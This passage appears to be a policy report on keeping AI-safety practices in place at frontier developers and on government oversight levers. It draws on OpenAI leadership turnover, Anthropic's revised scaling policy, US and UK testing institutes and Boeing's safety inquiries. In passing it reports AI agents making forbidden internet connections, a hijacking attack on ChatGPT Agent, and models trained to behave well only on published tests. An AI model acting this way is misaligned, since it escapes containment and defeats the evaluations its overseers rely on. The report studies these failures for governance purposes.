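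| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Since February 2026 | He was still in post in July |
| AGI readiness | Miles Brundage, as senior adviser | Start date unclear; left October 2024 | Other departments absorbed his team |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | At most 20 months, to November 2024 | Johannes Heidecke took over |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | About two years, to July 2026 | The safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, with Saachi Jain as interim head |
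| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | About 16 months, to February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members |

Some of these figures are approximate. Obsolete dates the Preparedness team from December 2023, but OpenAI had announced the team that October. Weng began building the safety systems team after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so her figure is an upper limit. OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's mission, so its work was further from engineering than that of the other teams.

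Microsoft took about two years to go from Bill Gates's memo to a mandatory security programme. Of the people in the table who have left their posts, only Heidecke clearly stayed for about that long. Someone who started at Microsoft when Gates sent the memo and stayed as long as Madry did would have left before Windows Server 2003, the effort's first major product, went on sale. The comparison is a little unfair, because frontier developers can add a check to their training software much faster than Microsoft could rebuild Windows. But people still need time to find out whether the check works, correct it and get used to it.

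OpenAI's Superalignment team failed even with famous leaders. OpenAI set it up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Obsolete, citing Fortune, noted that the team never received it. A leader who gets a promise like this should ask for the computing power in monthly instalments, with someone outside the research department checking that each one arrives.

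Madry's framework lasted better, although its contents changed. Candela helped prepare the second version, which OpenAI published in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was broadly pleased with it but noticed that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained to do better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The Financial Times reported the same month that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson said such descriptions weren't "very fair" and that the company's safety practices remained rigorous. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI kept the written policy but gave testers less time to carry it out.

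A former employee told Obsolete that, even inside OpenAI, it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, and who was working on them. A new head of preparedness would have the same trouble. Each safety leader should leave a successor a list of the checks in use, with the engineer responsible for each, the reason for it, and the date someone last tested it. After Candela left, OpenAI seems to have had no head of preparedness for about ten months, so someone else would have had to maintain any such list.

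OpenAI gave the chair of its Safety Advisory Group a one-year term, to combine continuity with fresh views. A new chair may well notice things that the last one had stopped seeing. But that is half the time Microsoft needed, and engineers who dislike a recommendation know roughly when the chair who made it will leave.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

A company can also drop a written commitment while the people responsible for it remain. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level of capability and it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes this commitment.

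Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. For example, its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and a single company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards needed for later models.

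*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, identifies competition as the main justification for changing the policy. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

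Williams and Freund's first reaction was that the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would have convincingly signaled that the danger was serious, whereas a report that admits a high risk and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. Anthropic would also still set its own safety goals and judge its own progress.

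They became more positive after studying the policy, partly because they had never thought a pause very likely. A footnote in the previous version had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also valued the new reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including models that only its staff use, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

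Their point about honesty is reasonable, but it doesn't make the pledge look any more durable. Anthropic removed the pledge largely because competitors were pressing ahead, which was the situation in which it was supposed to restrain the company. The company removed it before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what part the Responsible Scaling Officer played. Williams and Freund write that Holden Karnofsky led the development of the new version.

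The safeguards required by the old policy lasted better than the pledge did. Anthropic had built software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated this and other protections for the relevant models. The new policy commits the company to keeping them. They were already running by February 2026, at a cost Anthropic described as reasonable, while a pause would have added a new cost.

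Both companies paused some work later that year, so losing the pledge did not make pauses impossible. But most of these pauses lasted days or weeks, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. A pledge would matter most for a pause of many months with no end in sight, which neither company has tried.

### Executive Order 12344

The US government did much more to preserve Hyman Rickover's office. President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, just as Rickover was leaving. It made the director of the naval reactor programme responsible for safety and for everything else from research and design to crew training, maintenance and disposal. It required the director to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and gave the director direct access to the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy.

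The order also set the director's term at eight years. The two secretaries could end it early only if both agreed, so a Navy secretary frustrated by delays could not remove the director alone. In 1984 Congress provided that the order would stay in force until a law changed it, so a later president could not withdraw it.

Six directors have served and left since Rickover, and four of them stayed for about eight years. John Richardson left in 2015, after less than three years, to become head of the Navy. A fixed term can protect a director from dismissal, but the director can still be offered a better job. OpenAI similarly lost Madry as head of preparedness when it gave him other work. A company that wants its safety leader to stay should agree not to reassign that person during the term without the consent of its independent board directors.

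The order protected the office without specifying the reactor's design or the tests it had to pass. That approach would suit AI development, where tests may become useless within a year. But the government was preserving an arrangement that had worked for more than thirty years. No frontier developer has a safety post with a record like that, so it would be harder to know which powers to make permanent. A board could begin with a four-year term and joint approval for dismissal, then review the details when the term ended.

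### What makes a practice outlast its sponsor

A practice is more likely to last if keeping it takes less effort than removing it. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing connections unless someone allows them. A future security chief who took no interest in this setting would leave it alone, and an engineer who wanted a connection would have to ask for it. A weekly meeting to review connections is less likely to last, because it ends as soon as people stop attending.

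The cost of monitoring also matters because it continues after people have stopped worrying about the incident. A safety leader at OpenAI could protect the company's expensive monitoring by making it cheaper while people still remember why they need it. Even a modest saving might do more to keep the monitoring in place than another memo about Hugging Face.

Removing the practice should require agreement from someone other than its sponsor. Microsoft's programme had support from top management as well as from the security group, and an act of Congress backs the naval reactor director. At a frontier developer, the safety leader could ask that no major check be removed unless the board approves and publishes its reasons. Directors might still approve a bad decision, but they would have to do so openly, and engineers would know whom to ask about it.

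Other people must maintain the practice after its sponsor leaves. They should include engineers on the training teams, who tend to keep working on the systems when a reorganisation disperses the safety staff. If these engineers helped to build the check and it has caught their own mistakes, they have a reason to defend it to the next manager. A leader can test whether they keep the check going without supervision by taking a month's holiday and comparing the logs from before and during it.

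Finally, a practice has to be able to change if it is to last. OpenAI's August rule required monitoring for models at least as capable as Sol, which was a sensible level for that summer. In two years, almost every model the company trains may be above that level, and engineers may be wasting effort on models that are no longer dangerous by comparison. It would be better to make the duty to monitor dangerous models permanent and have someone reset the level every six months, recording a reason whenever they raise it.

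## What a government appointee can change inside a private developer

A government appointee who wants engineers at a private developer to work more safely has to act through her agency's staff. Suppose she wants the engineers to test every training environment for routes to the internet. First, she has to get agency staff to do something new, such as checking how well developers contain their models. Then those staff have to get the engineers to change what they do.

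Suppose an appointee's instruction has a 60% chance of changing what her agency does, and the agency's work then has a 20% chance of changing a developer's engineering. The chance that both happen is 12%. Even if her staff always did as she wanted, it would rise only to 20%. These numbers are invented, but an agency with little influence over engineering would limit even an excellent appointee in the same way.

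### From the appointee to agency staff

American regulators respond to new leaders. In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tracked the output of seven federal agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years, looking for shifts in enforcement and other activity at the times when politicians had tried to influence each agency. All seven responded, and new appointments mattered more than budget changes, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganisations.

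These counts measure how much work an agency did but not how well it did it. An inspector can double her inspections by spending half as long on each. Many of the early Reagan appointees also wanted less enforcement, and it is easier for a leader to reduce an activity than to increase it.

Anne Gorsuch ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from May 1981 to March 1983. She was a lawyer and former Colorado legislator who shared President Reagan's wish for lighter regulation. She cut the agency's budget by about a fifth, broke up its enforcement office and reorganised the lawyers who had worked there. The number of civil cases the EPA referred to the Justice Department fell by roughly half between 1980 and 1982.

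Many experienced staff left. Golden found open resistance to be rarer than the stereotype suggests, but some employees passed documents to Congress and the press. House committees were investigating how the agency ran Superfund, its programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Gorsuch withheld documents from them on Reagan's instructions, and in December 1982 the House voted to hold her in contempt. She resigned the following March.

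Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first head. By 1984 the agency was referring more civil cases than it had in 1980. But its workforce, which by the EPA's count fell from about 13,100 people in 1980 to 10,800 in 1983, did not pass the 1980 level until 1987. Even then, a new employee could not immediately replace someone who had spent ten years learning how factories hide their waste.

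An appointee can reduce an agency's activity much faster than she can build its skill. Gorsuch could stop a case in an afternoon. Ruckelshaus could restart cases fairly quickly, but only because enough people who knew how to bring them had stayed. This difference matters even more for AI testing, because a dozen good evaluators may be most of the good ones an agency has.

Staff can also resist for a while if they have the means. Wood (1988) found that the EPA's clean air enforcement moved against the administration's wishes, and concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and a zeal for using them. A small testing body that cannot punish anyone has far fewer means to resist.

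### From the agency to the engineers

The second link is harder for AI because the agency usually knows less about the work than the company does. It could order developers to use a particular network design, but the design might be out of date within a year. It could punish them for accidents, but serious accidents are rare and the punishment would come too late. The remaining option is to require each company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) called this management-based regulation, and thought it suited risks that a regulator can neither measure easily nor control with one rule for every company.

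The best evidence that it can work comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states required factories to plan how they would cut pollution, but let them choose their own targets and methods. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, just over 31,000 in all. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than the others, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The benefit seemed to fade after about six years.

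This result is striking because the rule did not require any particular reduction. In Massachusetts, a plant had to make a plan and have a trained planner certify it, but did not have to carry it out. However, factories reported their own releases, and states that adopted planning rules may have been putting other pressure on polluters. A total in pounds also doesn't account for differences in how poisonous the chemicals are.

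Planning probably helped because it made someone check where materials went. An engineer who has to trace every drum of solvent through a factory may discover that a third of it evaporates from an open tank. A lid costs little and reduces the amount of solvent the company has to buy. Similarly, a developer that has to trace every route out of its training systems could discover one it had overlooked, through a package server.

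However, factories and AI developers have different incentives afterwards. Wasted solvent costs a factory money, so a plan to save it can pay for itself. Closing a network route slows down researchers and brings in no revenue. A developer under pressure might therefore file a plan saying that "staff monitor agents for unexpected behaviour" but assign nobody to do it. An official who reads only plans would approve it because the missing assignment shows up only in practice.

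Two features of the factory programmes discouraged plants from complying only on paper. Plants had to publish their releases each year, so a neighbour or reporter could see whether the numbers were falling. In Massachusetts, a trained person also had to sign the plan. An AI agency could ask developers to do the equivalent, such as publish how many training runs started without a containment test and have a named engineer vouch for each plan.

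### What happened to the American testing centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, when President Trump had agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language.

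The centre has shown that government testers can prompt a developer's engineers to fix security flaws. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the centre's staff had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites on a user's behalf. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

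OpenAI did not have to be ordered to make this repair. The testers brought its engineers a working attack on their own product, and the repair was quick. Delaying a training run by a month is a much harder request, so the repair doesn't show that the centre could have got such a delay.

In April 2026 the administration dismissed the centre's new director within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. In August members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request from a company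 whose products the centre tests.

It is also unclear who directs the centre's staff. Around the time of the April dismissal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, to help manage the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan in October for three of the centre's senior officials to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

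Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw in a model three days before its release. She might now take it to Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross, or to the White House task force that coordinates federal AI policy. If one of them wants to warn the company and another thinks a warning would hurt American competitiveness, she may not know who has the authority to decide. The company might not know either, and could listen to whichever official it preferred.

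### Whether the White House helps or hurts

There is a reasonable case for moving the centre's leaders closer to the president. Reuters reported that a White House official told The Information the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A chief executive will probably respond sooner to the White House than to a division of NIST, and the move might also bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, because if each employee cost $250,000 a year, its $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and no computing.

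Critics worry that officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Even without lying, an evaluator whose boss has promised that America will lead the world in AI may describe a failed test as "an area for further work". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter. He thought this favoured secrecy and overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

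Secrecy need not stop a developer from acting on what testers find. OpenAI's engineers could repair ChatGPT Agent as soon as the testers told them what was wrong, whether or not the public knew. But if the company had refused, publication would have been one of the few ways to put pressure on it. Outsiders also need published findings to judge whether the centre still does good work.

The two views are compatible if White House officials and career staff make separate decisions. The officials could decide which risks matter most and call companies that refuse access, while career staff decide what a test showed and publish it on a fixed schedule. There is no sign yet of a written rule like this. Without one, whether the centre publishes an unflattering report on an American company's model will be an early clue to which view is right. A larger budget with no publications would suggest that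 the centre had begun advising the White House and stopped testing models for the public.

### The British institute's staff and access

Britain's AI Security Institute, which started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model either. Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported that most of the leading developers had still not let it test models before release, months after they had agreed to such testing at a summit.

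In the meantime, the institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead research, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

The British testers' access also improved. When they tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the software that monitors for misuse. They sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. With ordinary public access, they might have learned only that the model refused a request, and would have had to guess which protection had stopped it.

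The British institute's larger budget explains only part of the difference. The two bodies often test together, developers were under growing pressure to show that outsiders had examined their models, and the American centre got useful results on a small budget. But skilled testers give a company a reason to cooperate, because they find things its own staff have missed. A reputation for doing so takes years to build, and a government that changes directors twice in four months puts it at risk.

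Low pay makes it harder for the federal government to hire technical staff. Their salaries usually stop a little below $200,000, well under half of what OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. People do accept less pay for work they consider important, but they are less likely to if they expect a reorganisation before they finish their first project.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

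The agreement has four layers and creates no new legal requirements. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for the layers.

| Layer | What the companies committed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from getting into systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
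| Internal team | Check that the controls work and see that problems are fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the other layers' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

As in management-based regulation, each company chooses its controls and how strict to make them, but here no regulation requires the controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Two developers could therefore both pass their audits even if one had tested every training environment and the other had tested none.

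The layers closely resemble what Congress required for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Listed companies must have internal financial controls, independent auditors and an audit committee of independent directors. The chief executive must also certify the accounts personally, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones, while a public board inspects the auditors. The accord includes neither personal certification nor public inspection of auditors, so a developer can choose an undemanding auditor without breaking any promise.

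The accord will change some companies much more than others. OpenAI had a board safety committee and agreements with four outside evaluators by November, so it could meet several of the deadlines by describing what it already had. A signatory that had never hired an outside evaluator would have more to do. If the administration wants to know what the accord achieved, it should ask each company what it had in place on 28 September.

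An auditor can affect engineers by asking for logs they haven't been keeping. This depends on the terms of access, as it does for embedded assessors, the outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a period. Developers can restrict what evaluators see or stop using them. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The December dates are a small improvement because officials can ask on 1 January who has hired an auditor.

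### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, five days after the signing. Clayton, a lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term. He later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan, and had been director of national intelligence for only a few months when he took charge of the force. He had no experience in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

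Clayton's experience is more relevant than that makes it sound, because the SEC oversees the board that inspects auditors, so he has seen how a government checks controls that companies run themselves. He has said he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But those models depend on legal powers. For example, a bank talking with the Federal Reserve knows that the Fed can stop it from buying another bank.

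Clayton seems unlikely to press developers to slow down. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that in a September interview he called AI a national security issue but rejected a pause, because other countries would carry on. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He could still support better containment, since a model that breaks into other companies' systems is also a security problem. He would probably support a one-hour network test more readily than a gate that could delay an important run for weeks.

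The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Together they have influence over consumer protection, military research and federal hiring. Kupor's office could help with the shortage of testers by making it easier for agencies to hire technical staff quickly.

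The force has 120 days to produce a report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible costs of too much regulation. The report would be due on 1 February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) instead counts from the adoption of the force's charter on 15 October, which gives 12 February. Either way, the report should come after the accord's January dates, so the force could look at what the companies had done before deciding whether voluntary promises were enough.

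At its first meeting, the force commissioned a separate assessment from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor as AI czar, co-chairs the council. He has backed the idea of a slowdown, but wrote in September that AI leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. That is a fair reply to an executive who could delay his own launch, but it doesn't help much if a competitor won't delay.

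Democrats doubt that the force can achieve anything lasting. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. The history of Rickover's office, which is protected by an act of Congress, supports her objection. Without that protection, Clayton's force could be quickly abolished by a future president.

### Four levers that reach engineers

A government has four main ways to affect what a developer's engineers do: testing access, procurement, publication and legal duties.

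Testing access has the best record, since it led directly to repairs in 2025. An appointee can strengthen it by negotiating the details before a model is ready. Testers need enough time and a version of the model without its safeguards, and a named engineer should have to reply to each finding by a deadline. To assess containment, testers would also have to examine the training systems. However, a developer can withdraw voluntary access, perhaps when it has something to hide. The administration also has to decide who does the testing. American intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The agencies have skilled hackers and secure buildings, but their findings would be the hardest for anyone else to check.

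Government contracts influence engineers through the developer's sales team. If a contract requires a developer to prove that its agent can't leave an approved network, the sales team will soon ask the engineers for a test. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so an official could plausibly attach such a condition. But these sums are small compared with the companies' other revenue, and a developer could build a version that meets the condition for the government while training its other models as before.

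The government can also use its purchases to press a developer to weaken its restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company went to court. Whoever was right, a safety leader cannot assume that a government customer will support her.

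Publishing test results lets customers and rivals see them. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Carmakers redesign cars to get better results, although sometimes only for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private American group, introduced a crash test on the front corner of the driver's side. When it later tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in that test, only one did equally well. AI developers could similarly train a model to behave well only in published tests, so testers would have to keep some tests secret and change them often.

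A reluctant company can refuse anything a government appointee asks for unless the law requires it. Congress has passed no broad law on AI, but the force's reported charter includes considering whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a duty would also affect a company's internal procedures. If the law had required OpenAI to report unauthorised access within three days, the staff who noticed it in May 2026 would have needed a rule for passing on what they saw, and someone would have had to decide what to do about it that week.

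A reporting duty would need careful drafting. The events of May would not have counted under a duty that covered only incidents that harmed another company. If the duty covered every failed connection, officials would receive thousands of reports and read few of them. Heavy fines for honest reports would also discourage people from looking for incidents. California has had a narrower duty since January 2026, under a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

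In the meantime, officials can use existing law. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a developer that publicly announced a control under the accord and never used it. The Justice Department set up an AI task force in the autumn whose job includes writing guidance on prosecuting AI-related offences and evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). When deciding whether to charge a company, American prosecutors already consider whether its compliance programme works in practice. If the new guidance mentioned containment tests and working alarms, a developer's lawyers would have a reason to ask its engineers for the test and alarm logs.

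## Checking whether practice has changed

Boeing created the post of chief aerospace safety officer in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The officer reported to the chief engineer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had accepted Boeing's new safety management system in 2020. This system is a set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the remedies work. Two outside inquiries later looked at how far these changes had reached the people who design and build the aircraft.

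### Two inquiries at Boeing

Congress ordered one of them in a 2020 law. Experts from NASA, the FAA and elsewhere worked on it from March 2023 to February 2024. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held more than 250 interviews with people at every level of Boeing and at the FAA. Their conclusions are in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

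Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but many employees did not know about the safety management system or its purpose. The panel described a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing counted how many people had completed its safety training but did not measure whether they could apply it.

Boeing had also reorganised the more than 1,000 employees who approve designs and inspect work on the FAA's behalf, to make them more independent of the design engineers. Some of these employees told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The panel asked for measurements of whether such changes were working, but Boeing did not supply any.

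Boeing employees doubted that Speak Up, the company's system for reporting concerns, was anonymous, and they preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers then recorded and resolved those concerns. It did credit Boeing with a reorganisation that left fewer opportunities for retaliation and with training that had become more practical each year. The interviews may have understated the problems, because some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

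On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused doorway, blew out of a new Boeing 737-9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the cause in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed four bolts to open the plug so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody put the bolts back. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, which would have led to an inspection, but nobody made the record.

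People at Boeing had known for years that staff did not follow this rule reliably. The instruction was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases where it applied. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years. Internal audits had repeatedly found unauthorised removals, and staff filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024. In June 2023 the company began a formal risk review of removals, but had not finished the review by the time of the accident.

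The investigators also interviewed 15 production workers, front-line managers and contractors, none of whom could explain what a safety management system was. Boeing had not yet fully extended the system to the 737 production line, which it aimed to do in 2025. We can therefore learn little from the accident about what the safety officer could have achieved with a finished system, but it is good evidence that the system was not yet protecting aircraft on that line two years after the appointment.

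### What has changed at Boeing since

After the accident, Boeing chose six measures of the factory's condition and refined them with the FAA. They include employee proficiency, hours of rework per aircraft, and jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. These are much closer to the daily work than a count of completed courses. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the FAA said it had also fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing.

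Don Ruhmann became Boeing's second safety officer in March 2025 and has a staff of just over 1,200. In Aerospace America's *Don Ruhmann, Boeing’s chief aerospace safety officer*, he said he helped model how building the 737 MAX faster would affect the safeguards that stop defects reaching airlines. This suggests he had some influence over an important commercial decision, although the account is his own. He also called progress on culture "hard to measure".

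Boeing's other figures support his point. FlightGlobal reported that the company had given required safety and quality training to some 160,000 employees in 2024, another count of completions. The yearly number of Speak Up reports rose by 220%, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Staff may have come to trust the system, or they may have had more to complain about. AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) raised the same doubt about an earlier increase. In a November 2025 survey, 79% of employees said they were proud to work at Boeing, 12 percentage points more than in the previous one, according to Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026). That result doesn't show whether mechanics now keep removal records more reliably.

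Even if the factory is now safer, we can't tell how much the safety officer contributed. Ruhmann himself credits the change in culture to Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive after the accident. Closer attention from the FAA and the shock of the accident must have affected people too.

In 2023, Boeing had an officer with a large programme, a system that the regulator had accepted, and an annual safety report. These would have impressed anyone who judged the appointment by the company's announcements, but they did not show whether a mechanic in Renton who opened a door plug would create a removal record. Finding that out required comparing the parts that workers had removed with the records they had made. At a hearing in August 2024, Boeing executives spent much of their time on the improvements they had made since the accident. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told them that "this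 isn't a PR campaign for Boeing", according to Michigan Public (2024), and asked what had happened before the accident.

The NTSB itself had trouble answering that question. It planned to survey Boeing's staff in October 2024, but a strike halted production for seven weeks. Investigators dropped the survey because they decided the answers would no longer describe the factory as it was in September 2023. A safety leader who wants to show a change later should therefore take the first measurements on arrival, before changing anything.

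### Indicators and how people could game them

Software already records much of the work at a frontier developer, which makes changes in practice easier to check there than in an aircraft factory. The table gives indicators for each of the four degrees of change, from a written policy to a practice that continues after its sponsor leaves.

| Indicator | Degree of change | Where the data would come from | How people could game it |
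|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the policy | Policy is written | Dated versions of the text | Promise only what the company already does |
| Share of runs with a completed review | Gate exists | Launch software, compared with computing bills | Label a large run as an experiment, or approve it unread |
| Exceptions granted | Gate exists | Launch software | Widen the approved set-up so that fewer runs need an exception |
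| Launches delayed or altered | Staff follow the rule when unobserved | Old release schedules, with reasons recorded at the time | Set a late date in advance, or credit safety with a delay that a bug caused |
| Time from warning to action | Staff follow the rule when unobserved | Monitoring logs, messages and incident records | Start the clock late, or close the warning without fixing anything |
| Staff surveys | Staff follow the rule when unobserved | Anonymous answers held by an outsider | Ask about attitudes, or pressure people to answer well |
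| Promotions | Staff follow the rule when unobserved | Personnel records | Promote one well-known objector |
| The same figures a year after the leader goes | Practice survives | Logs kept from before the departure | Change the definitions so that nobody can compare the two periods |

**Completed reviews** are the easiest to count, but the total number of runs matters just as much. Suppose the launch software lists 200 high-risk runs, of which 180, or 90%, have a review. If the computing bills show another 100 runs of similar size that engineers had labelled as experiments and nobody had reviewed, the true share is 180 out of 300, or 60%.

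The count also doesn't measure the quality of a review. Observers in operating theatres have found that staff can record a checklist as complete when they have skipped most of it. A developer could test its reviewers by adding deliberately faulty environments to their queue, with a software block to keep them out of real runs. If every environment gets a review but the reviewers catch only 8 of 20 planted faults, the reviews are failing as a safeguard. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when.

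Exceptions can be too rare as well as too common. If nobody has asked for one in six months of tight deadlines, engineers may be bypassing the gate, and an auditor should look for runs that never reached it.

**The time from a warning to action** depends heavily on which event counts as the warning. OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face attack one day after the security alert, but 55 days after an agent's first forbidden connection to the internet. The longer figure is more useful because it includes the weeks in which people saw signs and did not pass them on. A developer should publish its slowest response as well as the average, since one slow response can cause most of the harm.

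**Staff surveys** work better when the questions are about events rather than attitudes. Nearly everyone will agree that safety matters, so it's more informative to ask engineers whether they started a run in the past month without finishing the network check. They may be afraid to admit this, but an old survey method protects them. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A yes therefore doesn't reveal whether that person skipped the check. Among 200 engineers, the coin alone should produce about 100 yeses. If 120 people say yes, about 20 of the 100 who answered truthfully had skipped the check, or 20%. The coin makes this estimate less precise, and with 200 people the true share could easily be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

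A rise in staff reports, like the one at Boeing, is easier to interpret alongside problems found in other ways. Suppose a developer finds 40 containment faults in a year, 10 of which staff reported before any alarm or audit detected them. If it finds 80 the next year and staff reported 60 of them first, the share reported first by staff has risen from 25% to 75%. That would be hard to explain by an increase in faults alone, and it suggests staff have become more willing to speak up.

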